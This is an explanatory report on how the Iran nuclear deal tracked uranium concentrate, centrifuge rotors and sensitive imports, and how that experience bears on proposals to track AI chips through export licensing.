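# The Iran nuclear deal's monitoring of uranium and centrifuge production as a model for tracking AI chips

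## Why the Iran deal monitored the supply chain

Iran concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) in Vienna on 14 July 2015 with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and close inspection of it. In return, the other parties lifted or suspended most of the nuclear-related sanctions on Iran's banking, trade and oil.

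The deal's full text is an annex to the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015), which endorsed it. Iran agreed to run no more than 5,060 of its first-generation centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, for ten years. For fifteen years, it would enrich uranium only at its Natanz plant, to no more than 3.67 percent, and hold no more than 300 kg of enriched uranium. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear programmes, would check that Iran kept to these limits. The deal expired on 18 October 2025, as The National's *Iran confirms end of nuclear deal and says its restrictions are considered terminated* (2025) reported. The IAEA no longer does the monitoring the deal called for, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program and UN Sanctions Reimposition* (2026).

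Much of the deal's monitoring took place well away from the enrichment plants. Inspectors also tracked centrifuge parts before they were assembled and uranium before it reached a centrifuge.

### From ore to enriched uranium

Natural uranium is almost entirely uranium-238. About 0.7 percent of it is the lighter isotope uranium-235, which sustains the chain reaction in most reactors and in a uranium bomb. Enrichment raises that share. Fuel for ordinary power reactors needs up to about 5 percent uranium-235, and weapons designers usually want about 90 percent.

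Iran had two working uranium mines in 2015, at Saghand and Gchine, according to the Arms Control Association's *Understanding the JCPOA*. A mill crushes the ore, extracts the uranium chemically and dries it into a powder called uranium ore concentrate, or yellowcake. Centrifuges need a gas, so a separate conversion plant turns the powder into uranium hexafluoride, which becomes a gas at a fairly low temperature, as the World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment* explains. Iran's conversion plant was at Isfahan.

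In a centrifuge, uranium gas spins inside a fast-turning cylinder called the rotor tube. The heavier molecules drift towards the wall and the lighter ones stay nearer the middle. One machine separates very little, so engineers pipe many together into cascades, often of 164 or 174 in Iran, and each stage further enriches the gas from the stage before. Rotor tubes must be strong and light, so manufacturers use high-strength aluminium, special steels or carbon fibre. Some designs join several tubes with flexible connectors called bellows, according to *Iran's Centrifuges* (2025), a background paper from Iran Watch, a website that tracks Iranian weapons programmes. Few workshops can make either part, because both require specialised equipment such as flow-forming machines, which shape metal into thin-walled tubes.

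So two supply chains meet at an enrichment plant, one of uranium and one of machines.

### The problem of a secret plant

An inspector at Natanz can measure the gas going in, the product coming out and the enrichment level in between, but those measurements don't show whether Iran is also enriching uranium at a site it hasn't declared.

A government that wanted a bomb would have good reason to use a secret site. If it diverted material or machines from an inspected site, it would risk being caught before it succeeded, and it would invite an attack on the equipment it needed. *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* (Lincy and Milhollin, 2025) notes that no country has ever tried this. Specialists call a rush to make a bomb using declared plants "breakout" and the secret route "sneakout".

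The second route was the bigger worry because Iran had concealed the Natanz plant from the IAEA, according to Iran Watch's *A History of Iran's Nuclear Program*. Iran then built another plant, Fordow, inside a mountain near the city of Qom, and the public learned of it only in 2009. Fordow was designed for about 3,000 centrifuges, which need roughly 32,000 square feet, or the area of two ice hockey rinks. The worry continued after the deal ended. In November 2026 the IAEA said in a confidential report that it was "increasingly concerned" about an enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran had declared the plant a year earlier but never let inspectors in, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The agency does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to The National's *IAEA expresses concern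 over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026).

The JCPOA monitored the supply chain because even a secret enrichment plant needs uranium and centrifuges. If inspectors account for all the concentrate that leaves the mills and every rotor tube that leaves the workshops, diverting either to a hidden plant will leave a discrepancy in the records. To avoid this, a cheating state would have to build a second supply chain in secret. According to *The Iran Nuclear Deal*, a guide from Harvard's Belfer Center (Samore, 2015), that would take a secret source of natural uranium, a secret conversion plant, a secret enrichment plant and secret workshops for uranium metal and weapon parts.

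The length of that list matters because each additional hidden facility makes it less likely that all of them stay secret. If each had a 70 percent chance of staying hidden (an invented figure), independently of the others, four would all stay hidden only about 24 percent of the time (0.7⁴). Real facilities are not independent, since the same people would run them and a single informant could expose them all, so the calculation gives only the direction of the effect.

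Supply-chain monitoring gives intelligence agencies more to find, but finding a secret duplicate chain would still depend mostly on spies and satellites. Western agencies detected both Natanz and Fordow before Iran had installed the first centrifuges there, without any expanded inspections. Samore therefore treats intelligence as the key to the whole arrangement.

### How much uranium and how many machines

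Two standard formulas in MIT's *Additional Note on Uranium Enrichment and Separative Work* (2001) determine the size of the duplicate chain. One example target is 25 kg of uranium enriched from its natural level to 90 percent, roughly enough for one bomb.

Enrichment splits a feed into a product and a waste stream. Call their masses F, P and W, and the uranium-235 fractions in them f, p and w. Neither uranium nor uranium-235 disappears on the way, so:

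F = P + W

F × f = P × p + W × w

Solving for the feed gives:

F = P × (p − w) / (f − w)

Natural uranium has f = 0.00711. Let the plant discard its waste at 0.3 percent, so w = 0.003. Then:

F = 25 × (0.90 − 0.003) / (0.00711 − 0.003) = 25 × 218.25 ≈ 5,456 kg

That is about 5.5 tonnes of natural uranium, of which 5,431 kg ends up as waste.

The second formula measures effort. A separative work unit, or SWU, is the standard unit for the work of separating the two isotopes. It has the dimensions of a kilogram, and the energy and equipment a plant needs grow in proportion to it. Each stream has a value per kilogram that depends on its concentration x:

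V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

The work is the value of what comes out minus the value of what went in:

S = P × V(p) + W × V(w) − F × V(f)

Here V(0.90) = 1.758, V(0.003) = 5.771 and V(0.00711) = 4.869. Without rounding along the way:

S ≈ 44 + 31,345 − 26,566 ≈ 4,823 SWU

The number of machines needed depends on each one's annual output, and estimates differed for Iran's first-generation model, the IR-1. The United States reportedly assumed 0.9 to 1.0 SWU a year and Iran 0.66, according to the Washington Institute, a think tank. Iran Watch calculates about 0.8 from the output data in IAEA reports. The later IR-2m and IR-6 models produce far more. Iran Watch assumes 4 SWU for the IR-2m and 6.6 for the IR-6 when it estimates timelines for a secret plant.

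| Assumed output per machine (SWU a year) | Machines needed to do 4,823 SWU in one year |
|---|---|
| 0.66 (IR-1, Tehran's figure) | about 7,310 |
| 0.8 (IR-1, from IAEA data) | about 6,030 |
| 0.9 (IR-1, low end of Washington's range) | about 5,360 |
| 4 (IR-2m) | about 1,210 |
| 6.6 (IR-6) | about 730 |

The 5,060 machines that the deal allowed, at 0.9 SWU a year each, would take a little under thirteen months. That is close to the usually quoted breakout time of one year, though the official estimate rested on further assumptions, including some use of the permitted stock of enriched uranium. The target quantity is also a convention. The IAEA's "significant quantity" is 25 kg of uranium-235, which is the amount in about 28 kg of 90 percent uranium. Using 28 kg raises the requirement to about 6.1 tonnes of feed, 5,400 SWU and 6,000 machines running for a year.

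Better centrifuges cut the number of machines in the table by a factor of seven, which also shrinks the building that has to be hidden. They don't change the 5.5 tonnes of uranium feed, which depends only on the mass balance. But a cheater can get by with less feed by extracting more uranium-235 from the waste, which takes more enrichment work. If the waste contains 0.2 percent uranium-235, the feed falls to about 4.4 tonnes and the work rises to about 5,680 SWU. Because extra machines can partly make up for a shortage of uranium, and extra uranium for a shortage of machines, a monitor who counts only one of them leaves a cheater some leeway.

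The counting also has to be accurate. *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline* (Chin and Lincy, 2017) puts Iran's stock of natural uranium hexafluoride at 550 tons when the deal took effect. The feed in the example, converted to hexafluoride, weighs about 8 tonnes, or 1.5 percent of that stock.

The whole calculation assumes that the cheater starts from natural uranium. After Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran Watch calculated what a secret plant would need to fuel five weapons (at a smaller 20 kg each). Starting from natural uranium, it would need 22.4 tonnes of feed and about 19,500 SWU. Starting from uranium already enriched to 60 percent, which Iran had begun making in 2021, it would need 167 kg and about 560 SWU. Almost all the enrichment work is done by that point, so the cheater needs neither a hidden mill nor a large hidden plant. The supply-chain argument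 therefore depended on the deal's caps on enrichment level and stockpile, and it weakened as Iran exceeded them.

Supply-chain monitoring also needs an unbroken count of the centrifuges produced. Iran stopped letting the IAEA monitor centrifuge production in early 2021. Iran Watch estimates that if Iran made 10 percent more machines over the next four years than it installed at declared sites, it would have 1,334 unrecorded advanced centrifuges. At the outputs Iran Watch assumes, those could provide about 6,100 SWU a year, which is more than the example requires.

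### Three layers of inspection

The JCPOA added its measures on top of two older sets of rules, and accounts of the deal often run them together.

Under its ordinary safeguards agreement, which the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires, Iran must declare all its nuclear material to the IAEA and let inspectors verify it. "Nuclear material" here means uranium pure enough to be made into fuel or enriched, so ore and most concentrate are outside the full accounting. The IAEA can ask for a "special inspection" of an undeclared site, but the agreement sets no deadline for settling a dispute about one.

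The Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that many countries have with the IAEA, covers earlier stages of the supply chain. It requires Iran to provide information about its uranium mines and concentration plants, and about factories that make enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit on 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already at the nuclear site concerned, but there is no firm deadline if Iran says it cannot arrange a visit. Iran signed its protocol in 2003 and stopped applying it in early 2006. Under the JCPOA, Iran resumed applying it provisionally and committed to seek ratification later. The protocol does not provide for a running count of uranium concentrate or centrifuge rotor tubes.

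The JCPOA added that count, which covered concentrate for 25 years and rotor tubes and bellows for 20. It also required case-by-case approval of sensitive imports for ten years and set a time limit for resolving disputes over access to suspicious sites. Iran and the IAEA had 14 days to agree, a commission of the deal's parties had 7 more to decide, and Iran then had 3 to comply. The 24 days began only after an exchange of questions with no time limit, as Samore points out, so the real wait could be longer.

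Whether a delay like that matters depends on what is being hidden. In 2003 Iran had more than six months to clean up the Kalaye Electric Company, a centrifuge research site, and IAEA samples still contained particles of enriched uranium. At Lavisan-Shian, a site suspected of centrifuge and weapons research, Iran bulldozed the buildings in 2004 and put in a garden and a playground, and inspectors found no nuclear traces. A workshop that makes rotor tubes handles no uranium, so it is more like Lavisan-Shian. Taking swabs later is a poor way to detect it, which is a strong reason to have seals and cameras on the production equipment from the start.

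Even then, the machine count could cover only what Iran declared. Its missile programme used some of the same flow-forming machines and carbon fibre as its centrifuge programme, and the deal did not require Iran to declare equipment in non-nuclear use. Samore concedes that the IAEA might be unable to confirm that Iran had declared every centrifuge.

The deal's uranium count applied to ore concentrate, while mines fell under the Additional Protocol. Under the wording the UN Security Council endorsed, Iran had to let the IAEA verify how much concentrate it produced or obtained from any other source, and confirm that all of it went to the conversion plant at Isfahan or a successor. Chin and Lincy distinguish between mines and concentrate, but summaries often get this slightly wrong. The Arms Control Association, for example, refers to 25 years of monitoring at "uranium mines and mills". Counting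 at the mill is sensible because ore is bulky and useless for enrichment until it has been milled. Counting concentrate also covers imports, which monitoring Iranian mines would miss. But the count would never have included uranium from an undeclared mine feeding an undeclared mill. Finding those sites would have depended on the protocol's broader access rights and on intelligence.

### The proposed parallel with AI chips

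Some proposals for governing AI apply the Iran deal's reasoning to the supply chain for AI chips, the specialised processors used to train or run large AI models. Inspectors cannot find a hidden data centre by visiting the ones they know about, but a hidden data centre big enough to train a leading model would still need a great many AI chips. Governments would therefore record the chips as they leave the factory and track the machines that could make more. The most important of these are lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on discs of silicon. In this comparison, AI chips correspond to centrifuges, and lithography machines correspond to flow-forming machines.

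## Continuous monitoring of uranium concentrate and centrifuge parts

The rules for tracking Iran's uranium and centrifuge parts take up a few short paragraphs of Annex I of the JCPOA. Inspectors have to weigh concentrate because it is a powder, but they can count and number rotor tubes, which are separate objects.

### Weighing the concentrate

Two paragraphs of the deal provided for the 25-year count of uranium concentrate. Paragraph 68 let the IAEA follow deliveries to the conversion plant using "containment and surveillance", which means seals, cameras and similar devices that show whether anyone has moved an item or used a machine between inspections. Paragraph 69 required Iran to supply the information needed to verify how much concentrate it produced and held.

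Inspectors need both kinds of information. Cameras at the conversion plant show what arrives, but they can't show what a mill made and sent elsewhere. Together, the two paragraphs let inspectors check a simple balance:

opening stock + production + imports − deliveries to the conversion plant = closing stock

Suppose Iran starts a year with concentrate containing 10 tonnes of uranium, produces another 40, imports 20 and delivers 55 to Isfahan (all invented figures). It should have 15 tonnes left. If inspectors find only 9.5, the missing 5.5 tonnes is about enough for one bomb. Weighing is never exact, so a cheater could try to pass off diverted uranium as measurement error. But if the mill's scale under-read production by 1 percent, only 0.4 tonnes a year would go unrecorded. Collecting 5.5 tonnes that way would take almost 14 years.

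### Counting rotors and watching the machines that make them

Paragraphs 79 and 80 required monitoring of rotor tubes and bellows for 20 years. Iran had to give the IAEA an initial inventory of all of them, including those inside assembled centrifuges, and report each change. Inspectors could check the inventory by counting and numbering the items and by using seals and cameras.

The rotor is a good part to track because every gas centrifuge needs one and few workshops can make it. Casings and pipes are much easier to make or buy. A longer rotor separates more uranium, but it bends and vibrates violently at certain speeds as it accelerates. Bellows matter because these flexible joints help the rotor get through those speeds intact.

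Counting both rotor tubes and bellows also allows a cross-check. A rotor made of four tubes needs three bellows, so 4,000 tubes should go with about 3,000 bellows. If inspectors found 3,600 bellows, they would want to know whether the extra 600 were spares or belonged to 200 rotors whose tubes were somewhere else.

Iran also had to declare the equipment it used to make these parts, and where that equipment was. The text that the UN Security Council endorsed names three kinds:

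- **Flow-forming machines** make metal tubes. A worker fits a short, thick-walled tube over a rotating core, and rollers press along the outside until the wall is thin and the tube is long.
- **Filament-winding machines** make carbon-fibre tubes. They wrap resin-coated fibre around a rotating core in layers, and the resin then hardens.
- **Mandrels** are the cores themselves. A mandrel sets the inner diameter of the tube, so it has to be very accurate, and its size is a clue to which centrifuge model the workshop is making.

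The IAEA could monitor this equipment continuously to check that Iran made centrifuges only for purposes the deal allowed.

Paragraphs 61 to 63 kept those purposes narrow. Iran had thousands of surplus IR-1 centrifuges in storage and had to use them to replace machines that broke. During the first ten years, it could make new IR-1s only if that stock fell to 500 or below, and then no faster than machines were failing. The IAEA would confirm that a machine had failed before Iran removed it, which made it harder for Iran to write off a working centrifuge and take it away.

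At the end of year eight, Iran could start making two advanced models, the IR-6 and IR-8, at up to 200 a year each. Until the end of year ten, it had to build them without rotors, so the up to 800 new machines allowed over those two years would have been unable to enrich uranium. Iran abandoned the deal's limits before this clause took effect, but the clause shows how important the negotiators considered the rotor. The limits also helped inspectors, because Iran would have had no good explanation for a workshop making large numbers of rotor tubes in the early years.

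### What a gap in the record does

If seals are intact and cameras have run without a break, inspectors can add the production they have observed to the last verified count instead of recounting everything on every visit. The IAEA calls this unbroken record "continuity of knowledge".

Suppose inspectors verify 1,000 rotor tubes in workshops that can make at most 100 a month. The cameras then go off for six months. When the inspectors return, Iran shows them 1,200 tubes. The real total could be anything from 1,200 to 1,600, because the workshops could have made as many as 600 in the meantime. Up to 400 tubes might be hidden. In general:

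largest possible hidden stock = last verified count + (maximum monthly output × months without monitoring) − count on return

If the gap lasts two years and Iran still shows 1,200 tubes, the possible hidden stock grows to 2,200. Inspectors can number the tubes they see and turn the cameras back on, which stops the uncertainty from growing but doesn't remove what has already built up. Records of production and raw material purchases might narrow the range, if inspectors trust them.

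The formula also shows why the deal covered machines as well as parts. Seals on the machines reduce the maximum output to zero. But if Iran could have installed another flow-forming machine during the gap, inspectors don't know the maximum output and can't set a reliable upper end for the range.

Even perfect monitoring depends on a complete first inventory. If Iran had hidden 300 tubes beforehand, the inspectors' first count would have been 300 too low, and so would every later count. Old purchase records might expose the hidden stock by showing that Iran had bought material for more tubes than it declared. Intelligence agencies or a defector might identify the warehouse where the tubes were kept. Any tube found without an inspector's number would also be evidence of a violation.

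Such discoveries do happen, but sometimes very late. Rauf (2025), in *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*, describes samples that inspectors took at three sites in 2019 and 2020. The samples pointed to nuclear material and contaminated equipment from work that Iran had abandoned in the early 2000s. Rauf, a former head of verification policy at the IAEA, adds that the agency did not find Iran's explanations technically credible. Inspectors found this evidence more than fifteen years after the work, even though it had left traces of uranium. Unused rotor tubes would leave none.

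### Five years of monitoring

The IAEA began monitoring the deal on 16 January 2016. US President Donald Trump announced on 8 May 2018 that the United States was leaving it. Exactly a year later, Iran began dropping its commitments step by step, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

At first, Iran broke the deal's limits but let the inspectors stay. They recorded enrichment above the 3.67 percent cap from July 2019, at Fordow from November 2019 and to 20 percent from January 2021. On 23 February 2021, Iran stopped implementing the deal altogether and no longer let the IAEA verify concentrate, rotor tubes, bellows or centrifuge production. Monitoring was planned to last 25 years for concentrate and 20 years for rotor tubes and bellows, but both ended after just over five years.

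The IAEA tried to keep its monitoring record continuous through a temporary arrangement. Its cameras would keep running, and inspectors would service them every three months, but the recordings would stay in Iran under seal. If Iran returned to the deal, the agency could review the recordings to fill the gap in its record.

Four months later, on 23 June 2021, cameras at Karaj, near Tehran, where Iran made centrifuge parts, were damaged in what Iran called an Israeli sabotage operation, according to NDTV. Some of the data was lost, and the IAEA could not install new cameras until December. It could not be certain that Iran had made nothing there in the meantime, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022).

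In January 2022 inspectors sealed all the production machines at Karaj and set up cameras in a new workshop at Isfahan (IAEA, 2022). In April they installed cameras at Natanz and then unsealed machines that Iran planned to use to make rotor tubes and bellows (IAEA, 2022). Inspectors still controlled when the machines could run, but they couldn't see the recordings of what the machines produced.

On 8 June 2022 Iran told the IAEA to remove its monitoring equipment. Inspectors began the next day, and by 11 June they had removed 27 cameras and two other instruments. The agency thought it might still be able to check Iran's figures if the cameras were reinstalled within three or four weeks, but they were not.

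That September, in another report titled *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022), the agency set out what it would need to restore its knowledge of Iran's production. Iran would have to hand over all its records, and the agency would have to check them, apply extra inspection measures and establish whether the sealed recordings were complete. Even if all of that went well, the IAEA expected "considerable challenges" in confirming the number of centrifuges. The Cipher Brief (2022) pointed out that the agency would have about a year and a half of video to review. By November the IAEA (2022) was warning that establishing a new baseline would take a long time. In 2025 the IAEA said that it would not be able to restore its knowledge of the production and stocks of centrifuges, rotors, bellows and concentrate.

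Inspectors meanwhile kept visiting the enrichment plants, where Iran's ordinary safeguards agreement still gave them access. The same 2025 report lists the dates of their last checks, which show how much earlier the supply-chain monitoring ended.

| What inspectors checked | Last check |
|---|---|
| Uranium ore concentrate | February 2021 |
| Centrifuge production limits | February 2021 |
| Rotor tubes, bellows and the machines that make them | February 2021 |
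| Main enrichment plant, Natanz | 27 May 2025 |
| Fordow enrichment plant | 10 June 2025 |
| Pilot enrichment plant, Natanz | 11 June 2025 |

For more than four years, the IAEA could count the centrifuges installed at declared plants but could not tell whether Iran had made others.

The monitoring was not expensive. The IAEA put the cost of verifying all of Iran's JCPOA commitments and applying the Additional Protocol at €10.4 million a year in 2025. Of that, €4.6 million came from voluntary contributions rather than the agency's regular budget. The concentrate and rotor counts would have been only part of the total.

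### Strikes, sanctions and the Isfahan plant

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites from 13 to 24 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. Just before the attacks, Iran had more than 20,000 centrifuges installed at its three known enrichment plants, about four times as many as the deal had allowed to operate. The strikes also hit places that made centrifuge parts. The IAEA concluded from satellite images that they had destroyed two buildings at Karaj and hit a workshop at Isfahan and a building at the Tehran Research Center, where Iran made and tested advanced rotors. Such images can't show how many finished rotors Iran had already moved elsewhere.

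The IAEA withdrew its inspectors by the end of June, and on 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation. The two sides agreed on new inspection procedures in Cairo on 9 September, but the agreement broke down after UN sanctions returned later that month.

The sanctions came back through a procedure called "snapback", which Resolution 2231 had set up in 2015. Any party to the deal could notify the Security Council that another party was seriously failing to meet its commitments. The old sanctions would then return automatically unless the Council adopted a resolution within 30 days to keep them lifted. Because any permanent member could veto that resolution, none could use its veto to stop the sanctions from returning. France, Germany and the United Kingdom used the procedure, and the sanctions returned on 28 September 2025.

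Iran disputes that this was legitimate. On 18 October it told the UN that Resolution 2231 had expired and that all the nuclear-related sanctions were over, as Rauf recounts. The resolution was due to expire ten years after the deal's formal adoption, but its ninth paragraph prevented this if the old sanctions had already returned. The disagreement therefore depends on whether the September snapback was valid. The three European governments and the United States call the restored resolutions "a clear, legal and operational reality" in the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026). The IAEA's board has sided with them in practice by asking the agency to report on whether Iran is complying.

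The restored resolutions require Iran to suspend all enrichment, which is stricter than anything in the JCPOA, but the IAEA has no way to check whether Iran complies. Inspectors returned to many of the undamaged sites in the autumn of 2025, but Iran declared the Cairo agreement over on 20 November and kept them out of the bombed ones. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, and inspections stopped once more. By June the agency could provide no information on how many centrifuges Iran had or whether it was still making them, according to its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026).

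In September 2026 the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the UN Security Council. Russia and China voted against, and because both can veto Council action, the Arms Control Association judged in *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) that the Council was unlikely to act. In November Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring could not go ahead while the US president was threatening more attacks, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). The Western governments replied that no technical obstacle was keeping inspectors out. Inspectors had visited only the Bushehr power plant in the previous quarter, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026).

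Iran declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. The IAEA planned to inspect it on 13 June, but the bombing began that day. The plant remains uninspected, and the IAEA still cannot locate it. Diplomats believe it is in a tunnel network at Isfahan, according to Reuters. If the rotor count had continued, inspectors would at least have had an estimate of how many centrifuges Iran could have put in the plant.

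### Did the monitoring work?

The monitoring arguably worked for as long as Iran allowed it. The IAEA kept its record of concentrate and rotors for five years at modest cost. The United States left the deal for reasons other than inspectors losing track of centrifuge parts. When Iran began breaking the deal's limits in 2019, inspectors could say what had changed and when.

That defence is fair, but the evidence for it is limited. Inspectors recorded breaches only at plants they were already visiting, and Iran told them about many of the changes. There was no known attempt to divert parts in secret during the rotor count, so it is unclear how well the count would have detected one.

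The other reading is that the system depended on consent, which Iran could withdraw at any time. The IAEA described the JCPOA measures as "voluntary", and in June 2022 the first cameras came down one day after Iran's letter. The Security Council's backing was also due to end in October 2025, while the rotor count was meant to continue until 2036 and the concentrate count until 2041. Even if nobody had broken the deal, monitoring in those later years would have depended on the parties' willingness to continue.

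Access under the safeguards agreement, a binding treaty, lasted more than four years longer than access under the JCPOA and ended only when the bombing started. The IAEA insists that Iran cannot suspend the agreement under any circumstances, while Iran replies that the agreement has no provisions for wartime. Inspectors have still not entered the bombed sites.

Both readings are right about part of the record, and how useful an old count remains depends on what it measured. The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent on 13 June 2025, and inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of it. Nobody outside Iran knows for certain where it is now. But the strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three plants known to be enriching uranium, so the old figure is still a reasonable upper limit unless the Isfahan plant or another hidden one has been running. The last rotor count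 is not an upper limit, because Iran kept making centrifuges for years after inspectors could no longer monitor the workshops.

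## Approving imports and checking where they end up

Counting rotor tubes inside Iran did not control the carbon fibre and alloys that Iranian firms could buy abroad. Before 2003, much of Iran's nuclear and missile work relied on goods obtained secretly through front companies, universities and diplomatic channels, according to the Washington Institute's *Iran's Procurement Channel (Part 1)*. The JCPOA therefore created a "procurement channel" that, for ten years, required foreign governments to get UN approval before anyone on their territory could sell Iran certain sensitive goods.

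Most of these goods were on two lists from the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries. One covers items made for nuclear use, and the other covers dual-use items, which have civilian uses but could also help a nuclear programme. Governments also had to seek approval for any unlisted item they thought could contribute to activities the deal didn't allow. The rules extended to related training, financing and brokering, and to Iranian investment in uranium mines abroad.

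### One shipment of carbon fibre

Suppose that in 2017 a German company wants to sell carbon fibre to an Iranian maker of gas cylinders. The sale needs approval because a workshop could also wind the fibre into centrifuge rotor tubes.

The German government has to apply on the company's behalf. Under the text that the UN Security Council endorsed, Germany describes the fibre in its application, names the seller and the buyer, and states what the fibre is for and where the buyer will use it. An Iranian authority signs an end-use certificate confirming the stated use. Germany can add the licence number, contract date and transport details after applying, but must do so before the fibre ships.

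The application goes to the Security Council, which shares it with the deal's Procurement Working Group. Iran sits on this group alongside the six other governments in the deal. An EU official coordinates the work but takes no part in the decision.

Each member has 20 working days to approve or reject the sale, and any member can ask for 10 more. If nobody has objected after 30 working days, the group recommends approval. One objection blocks the sale, but any two members can then refer it to the Joint Commission, the deal's main committee, which has 10 working days to decide. The same governments sit on the commission and it works by consensus, so the objector can block the sale again, and referral mostly gives the other members time to persuade the objector.

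If the recommendation is favourable, the sale goes ahead unless the Security Council adopts a resolution to reject it within five working days. Any permanent member can veto that resolution. It is therefore easier to stop a sale in the working group, where one government's vote is enough, than in the Council, where it takes a majority and no vetoes. The United States gave up its vote in the working group when it left the deal in May 2018. The process takes up to 40 working days, or 50 (about ten weeks) with a referral.

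Once the fibre arrives, Iran has to let German officials verify how the buyer uses it, and the Joint Commission can lend them experts. IAEA inspectors have a right of access only for goods on the nuclear list, so the quality of checks on dual-use goods depends on the exporting government's effort. Carbon fibre is hard to check because the buyer uses it up. An official can find a machine tool on a factory floor, but to account for fibre would have to compare the amount delivered with the number of cylinders made.

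Some trade didn't need approval in advance. Governments could allow sales of certain equipment and fuel for light-water reactors, the most common type of power reactor, and notify the Council within ten days. They had to give ten days' notice for three projects that the deal called for: converting part of the Fordow plant to make stable isotopes, swapping Iran's surplus enriched uranium for natural uranium, and rebuilding the Arak reactor. The exporting government still had to have the right to verify where and how Iran used the goods.

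The channel was due to close on 18 October 2025. It could have become a simple notification system earlier if the IAEA had concluded that all of Iran's nuclear material was in peaceful use, but the agency never reached that conclusion. Under Resolution 2231, the channel would also end if the old UN sanctions returned. If the snapback of those sanctions in September 2025 was valid, the channel closed three weeks early.

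### Thirty-seven requests

By June 2018, nearly two and a half years after the deal took effect, the channel had received 37 applications, far fewer than many officials had expected. That was slightly more than one a month. Of these, 24 were approved, three failed, seven were withdrawn and three were still under review.

The working group kept meeting without the United States. By late May 2025 it had met 99 times, according to the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 28 May 2025 from the President of the Security Council* (2025). It held five of those meetings in the preceding six months, when it had no proposals to review. The letter gives no running total of proposals.

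Meanwhile, sensitive goods were heading to Iran without approval. In April 2018 the United Arab Emirates told the UN that it had seized four shipments of dual-use items bound for Iran between May 2016 and December 2017. They contained 40 tungsten segments, ten capacitors, a titanium rod and a mass spectrometer, which identifies substances by the mass of their particles. Shortly afterwards the United States told the UN that Iran had illicitly obtained two rotor materials, aluminium alloys and carbon fibre, of types that needed approval. The UN began a review but did not say which countries had supplied the materials.

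The Washington Institute offers several explanations for the low number of requests. Banks were reluctant to finance any trade with Iran, let alone trade in dual-use goods. Some exporters may not have known the rules, especially in countries with weak export controls. Iranian firms had spent three decades building networks to evade sanctions and apparently kept using them. Firms that couldn't find willing banks kept smuggling, which made banks even more reluctant.

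US sanctions probably explain much of the later inactivity. From November 2018 they covered much of the trade that the channel was meant to approve, and applying revealed the exporter's name to the Security Council, where the United States still had a seat. But almost all of the 37 requests came before the United States left the deal, so the new sanctions can't explain the slow start. Ignorance of the rules also explains only part of the problem. Iran had helped write the rules, and its authorities had to sign the end-use certificates, so Iranian buyers could have told their suppliers what to do.

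Iran replied, correctly, that the exporting state was responsible for seeking approval, a rule Iran had insisted on in the negotiations. But Iran could also have refused any delivery that arrived without approval, as the Washington Institute points out. The low number of requests is therefore a poor measure of how much sensitive trade there was. The working group could examine only the sales that governments submitted, and nobody has published a reliable count of the rest.

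### Who approves an AI chip export

Export licensing for AI chips has the same weakness, but the buyer's government has no vote on licenses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022. Its rules cover many chips made outside the United States because those chips are made with US technology.

On 19 November 2026, BIS began requiring a licence to export advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, as it already did for China and other restricted countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS added the five countries because of the risk that buyers there would pass chips on. Most sales to US-headquartered companies in those countries are exempt, but the exporter has to report them. The rule also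 formally ended most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have set worldwide licensing tiers. BIS had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule.

The November rule also covers chips that never enter China. A Chinese company can rent computing power from a data centre abroad, and BIS (2026) presents the rule as a way to prevent this. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries.

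The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of about 15,800. The threshold therefore equals roughly 760 H100s. Data centres that already provide this much to such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

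BIS also controls exports of chipmaking equipment. It needs allies' help because the leading makers of lithography machines are in the Netherlands and Japan, which issue their own export licences. The November rule also tightened the checks on factories that make advanced chips for other companies. These factories must presume that such a chip is a restricted data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise. They now have fewer ways to show this if BIS has not approved the chip's designer.

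BIS can change its rules quickly because it doesn't negotiate them with buyers. But those rules bind companies and can't oblige another government to admit inspectors, whereas Iran had promised under the nuclear deal to let exporters in to verify end use.

A government that has no vote on whether a sale is approved can still refuse to let the goods in. The United States decides case by case whether to allow sales to China of Nvidia's H200, which is a generation behind its Blackwell chips. Crawford (2026) recounts in *Where Are the Chips Now?* that Reuters found about 600,000 H200s sitting in Hong Kong because the Chinese government had not approved large-scale imports. Tang and Tran (2026) argue in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that H200 sales help Chinese companies train leading models in the short term without slowing China's effort to replace American chips.

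### How many chips get through

Smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, according to one estimate cited in Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026). That would be enough chips to build one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. The article does not say who made the estimate, though it mentions statistical models by two research groups, Epoch AI and the Center for a New American Security.

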